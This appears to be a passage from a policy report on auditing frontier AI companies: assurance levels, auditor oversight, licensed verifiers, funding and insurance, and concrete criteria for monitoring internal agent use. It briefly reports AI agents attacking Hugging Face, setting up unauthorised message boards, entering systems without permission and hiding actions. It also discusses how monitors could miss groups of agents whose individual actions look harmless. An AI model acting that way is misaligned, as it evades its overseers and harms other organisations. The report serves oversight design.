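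A shortage of skilled people is more likely to hold back audits than a shortage of money. Specialist nonprofits and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety assessment. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year. Illinois will require audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million, so even a $5 million audit would cost each of them less than 1% of revenue.

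Audits at the higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor can assess one model correctly but misjudge the company's overall risk, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the auditor might test a well-protected public product while engineers use a riskier research model internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model of this kind.

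Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they stand to gain from a larger audit market. But the proposal is unusually explicit about what each level would miss, and a purely commercial pitch would probably omit those limitations.

### Findings that expire

An annual audit can become outdated quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a 2024 estimate that a major model came out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, three would come out between annual audits.

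Brundage and colleagues would tie each audit finding to specific conditions, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed materially, the finding would be suspended until an auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine areas that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and would review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened. Automated checks would monitor the model's behaviour for changes between reviews.

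Certificates in information security and aviation already remain valid only while the holder meets certain conditions. Frontier AI, however, has no agreed definition of a material change that would cancel an audit finding. If every small update counted, auditors would do little except renew findings, but if only a new model counted, a developer could switch off a safety filter and keep its certificate. Developers would also have to report many changes themselves, so expiry works best when auditors can detect changes independently.

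### A standards board and an overseer of auditors

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, go further and argue that writing fixed audit standards for AI is harmful, because competing standards proliferate, contradict each other and go out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and generate images. Other people's software can also create dangers that the developer's tests never covered. Early language models could only produce text until programs such as AutoGPT connected several copies of a model and had them carry out multi-step plans.

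Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising auditing standards and methods. The standards would cover a company's safety culture as well as how it builds and monitors its models. People affected by AI would help decide what auditors examine.

The case against fixed standards is strongest for tests of particular model abilities. Requirements about the auditor's independence, access and time should stay valid much longer, since an auditor needs enough time whatever the model can do. A standards board can also be slow. The 2024 revision of ISA 570, the going-concern standard, takes effect only in December 2026. A board for AI would probably need the power to issue temporary requirements within weeks.

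Better standards have little effect if auditors ignore them, so Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit would accredit auditors and inspect their work, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than the civil service does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Its board would include many people from outside the AI and audit industries, and several governments might share the power to appoint and remove members.

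The overseer could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could also measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the criteria were too vague, though auditors could also agree because they had missed the same problem.

The PCAOB's record suggests some caution, because inspectors can find poor work without being able to stop it. Brundage and colleagues report that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about inattention to detail and box-checking, more than two decades after Congress created the board. In their appendix, they recommend combining standard evidence requirements with the auditor's judgment about wider risks. They also suggest treating a developer's published safety report on a model like a set of accounts, and the developer's safeguards like internal financial controls.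 An auditor would then check whether the published claims were true and whether the safeguards worked.

### Government, private and internal auditors

The government could also carry out some of the audits itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work when the possible harm was severe and uncertain, checks were expensive, and auditors needed sensitive information. Private auditors tended to do more when the risks were well understood or there were too many companies for a public body to examine.

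Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests for severe risks when those tests require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. Public bodies would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union, because up to a dozen auditors might work on a single threat. That is plausible, since the UK's AI Security Institute already reports more than 100 technical staff.

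This division keeps the most sensitive information away from firms that might also work for a rival, and gives the highest-stakes tests to people the developer doesn't pay. But Stein and colleagues studied who performs audits in each industry, not whether the audits work. Governance audits may also need more public involvement than they suggest. Financial auditors have mature methods and public oversight, but they gave no warning before three-quarters of the UK's largest corporate collapses.

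A public body can also gradually hand its work back to the companies it oversees. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator delegated more and more certification to manufacturers, until Boeing itself was certifying 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived "undue pressure" from management.

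Gomez and colleagues look at auditors inside the company. An internal audit department reports directly to the board, so managers can't keep its findings to themselves. The department can examine a model's behaviour, the systems around the model, or the way managers make decisions. Checking only how managers make decisions can be misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and written procedures for incidents, but it had not fixed known software weaknesses.

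They prefer a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The executive could keep the most sensitive material in-house and let the specialists examine the rest. Internal auditors could also hear about problems from colleagues, such as the OpenAI researchers who knew that models had been setting up unauthorised message boards. But a rapid review outside the annual plan would take six to eight weeks. The attack on Hugging Face began three days after OpenAI started the experiments behind it, so only continuous checks could have warned of it.

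Internal audit has existed since the 1930s and is normal in listed companies and banks. Internal auditors can warn the directors, but the warning goes no further if the directors do nothing, so internal audit can't replace an outside auditor with a duty to tell the government.

### Licensed verifiers and the sale of speed

In another model, the government sets the level of safety developers must achieve and licenses private organisations to check that they do. These independent verification organisations compete for developers' business. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned a similar idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government can't keep up with the technology and that companies can't be trusted to grade themselves. Verifiers could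 improve their tests without waiting for a new law.

In the voluntary version, a certified developer gets some protection from lawsuits. A verifier can lose its licence if the developers it certifies fall short of the government's standard. The FRONTIER Act would instead make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl objects that verifiers will compete on speed and price. A verifier that does more than the government's minimum takes longer and charges more, so developers will choose one that does less. Banks similarly took their mortgage securities to whichever rating agency would give the highest grade before the 2008 financial crisis. Customers may not correct the problem, because they bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe and may prefer a product with fewer restrictions.

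Speed is probably the greater temptation when a developer chooses a verifier. If a new model would earn $5 million a day (an invented figure) and a thorough verifier took 30 days longer than a quick one, the delay would cost the developer $150 million, far more than a $1 million audit fee. Having someone else pay the fee would therefore not be enough if the developer could still choose the verifier.

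Supporters of licensed verifiers expect competition to have the opposite effect. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts a "race to the top on evaluations". This could happen if buyers wanted demanding tests, as an insurer might, but a developer in a hurry has little reason to want them. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes a better argument for the FRONTIER Act. Under the Act, developers couldn't opt out, and a government body would decide how much risk was acceptable. That would stop verifiers from competing to offer a looser limit, but they could still compete by testing less thoroughly against the same limit.

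Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, defend licensed verifiers by arguing that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents of July 2026 if the companies had kept quiet. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face detected and first disclosed the attack on its own systems, but it fits Anthropic's breaches well. They also expect a market for verification to draw expertise out of the AI companies and give insurers a basis for assessing risk. They don't address Scholl's point that developers could pick the quickest verifier. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has a stake in the success of the licensed-verifier model.

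Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. A regulator could preserve competition by giving more assignments to verifiers whose findings held up when someone repeated their tests, much as the Gujarat trial paid auditors for accuracy. If there were enough verifiers, they would then compete to satisfy the regulator rather than the developer.

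A pilot programme in Connecticut will provide some evidence about this market. It allows up to five approved verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The results may reveal little about catastrophic risks, because those laws mostly don't address them.

### Paying assessors without depending on the client

One simple safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from a single client. Brundage and colleagues noted that other fields use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that earned all its fees equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each, so it would need other clients to meet the limit. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a particular payment model, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

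In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even $10 million would pay for several Level 2 audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate assessors after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

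Initial funding would come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. If contributions remained voluntary, a company could respond to a harsh report by leaving. A compulsory levy would prevent this, and a regulator could assign the assessors even if a separate body held the funds.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to pay for an accurate assessment. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example, in which a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. That association was the beginning of the TÜV inspection organisations. One of today's TÜV companies, TÜV SÜD, certified the Brumadinho dam for its owner.

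Insurance is better suited to boilers than to AI catastrophes. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn from the accidents, and each explosion did limited damage. Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, but its policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, so the insurer has far too little reason to pay for a deep audit. It might also respond to a bad finding by raising the premium without telling anyone else about the danger.

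Insurers also know too little about the risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a reliable way to verify their customers' security. A post on the Institute for Law and AI blog, by someone who works for an AI insurance start-up, says that verification for insurers could become another box-ticking exercise.

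Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster insurance programme, in which developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. The fee would reflect the risk, and Trout recommends basing it on computing power. Computing power is easy to measure, but a fee based on it alone would charge careful and careless developers the same rate.

### What anyone has tried

| Feature | Use outside frontier AI | Use in frontier AI |
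|---|---|---|
| Stated assurance levels | Limited and reasonable assurance in other audits | Some reviews at about Level 1; Levels 3 and 4 only proposed |
| Findings that expire after a change | Information security and aviation | Only proposed |
| Permanent standards board | Financial accounting | Only proposed, though some evaluators follow the voluntary AEF-1 |
| Overseer of auditors | US financial audit | Only proposed |
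| Government testers | Aviation and nuclear power | UK AI Security Institute, with developers' consent |
| Internal audit that reports to the board | Listed companies and banks | Similar teams promised in the White House accord |
| Licensed, competing verifiers | Credit rating agencies are a close relative | FRONTIER Act, still a bill; Connecticut's pilot covers AI more broadly |
| Central payment and random assignment | Gujarat's pollution audits | Only proposed |
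| Inspection by insurers | Steam boilers | Only proposed for catastrophic risks |

Another industry's use of an audit feature doesn't prove that the feature works there. Only the Gujarat trial used random assignment to compare a reformed audit system with the old one, and it tested several changes together.

### Rewriting one vague principle

If a law requires that "the developer maintains adequate monitoring of internal model use", a developer could store logs that nobody reads and call this adequate, and an auditor would have little basis for disagreeing. Gomez and colleagues suggest more specific questions, such as whether logs capture the relevant activity, whether alerts lead to action, and whether staff can contain an incident. The version below turns these questions into requirements. All its numbers are invented.

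| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Measure | Logs cover at least 99% of the computing time that AI agents use. The monitoring system flags at least 90% of 200 incidents planted by the auditor. Staff stop a simulated escape within an hour. |
| Evidence | Computing records taken directly from the system that allocates the chips, compared with the monitoring logs; results of the planted incidents; interviews with staff the auditor selects |
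| Event that triggers a review | A new model enters internal use, the monitoring system changes, or engineers switch off safeguards for a test |
| Reporting threshold | Logs cover less than 95%, the system flags less than 80% of planted incidents, or staff fail the escape drill. Auditors must also report any real case of agents entering a system without permission, hiding their actions or exchanging unauthorised messages. |
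| Recipient | The regulator and an independent committee of the board, at the same time |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the auditor first sees the evidence |

The auditor gets the computing records directly from the source, a step EY skipped when it checked Wirecard's cash. The time limit for issuing a warning starts when the auditor sees the evidence, so the auditor can't delay the warning by putting off a conclusion. The first report might be wrong, but the auditor could correct it later.

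The number of planted incidents matters too. If the monitoring system's true detection rate is 90%, a test with 200 planted incidents will usually give a result within about four percentage points of that. The chance of a result below 80%, which would trigger an urgent report, is less than one in 10,000 with 200 planted incidents but about 4% with 20. Results between 80% and 90% would go into the ordinary audit report as a failure to meet the criterion.

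A developer could meet every numerical requirement and still be in danger. If it ran 50,000 similar agents, 99% coverage could leave 500 unwatched, perhaps all in the same risky experiment. A monitoring system that judged each agent separately could catch the planted incidents but miss a group of agents whose individual actions looked harmless. The developer could also tune its system to the kinds of incident that auditors usually plant. The requirement covers only internal use, so it would not apply to a badly configured test at an outside contractor.

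More rules, such as requiring a separate coverage figure for each experiment, could close some of these gaps. But rule-writers mostly learn what to include from past incidents. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to list unauthorised messages between agents.

The law could therefore keep a broader duty alongside the precise criterion, requiring the auditor to tell the same recipients about anything else it believed could lead to severe harm, even if the developer had met every numerical requirement. This duty is vague, so it would need strong enforcement. In the earlier reporting example, an auditor lost 5 by reporting a problem but faced an expected penalty of only 0.5 for staying silent about one the rule missed. If the broader duty raised the chance of being held at fault from 5% to 30%, the expected penalty would rise to 3, which is still less than the loss from reporting.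 Doubling the fine as well would raise it to 6, and the auditor would report.

The duty would also produce some reports about trivial worries, so reports should go to the regulator confidentially. To discourage silence, the law could require every audit report to list the auditor's other concerns or state that it has none. A regulator who later found a concern in the auditor's notes could show that the statement was false. An auditor who heard in May 2026 that OpenAI's models were setting up message boards might not have realised how serious this was, but would at least have had to decide whether to write it down.
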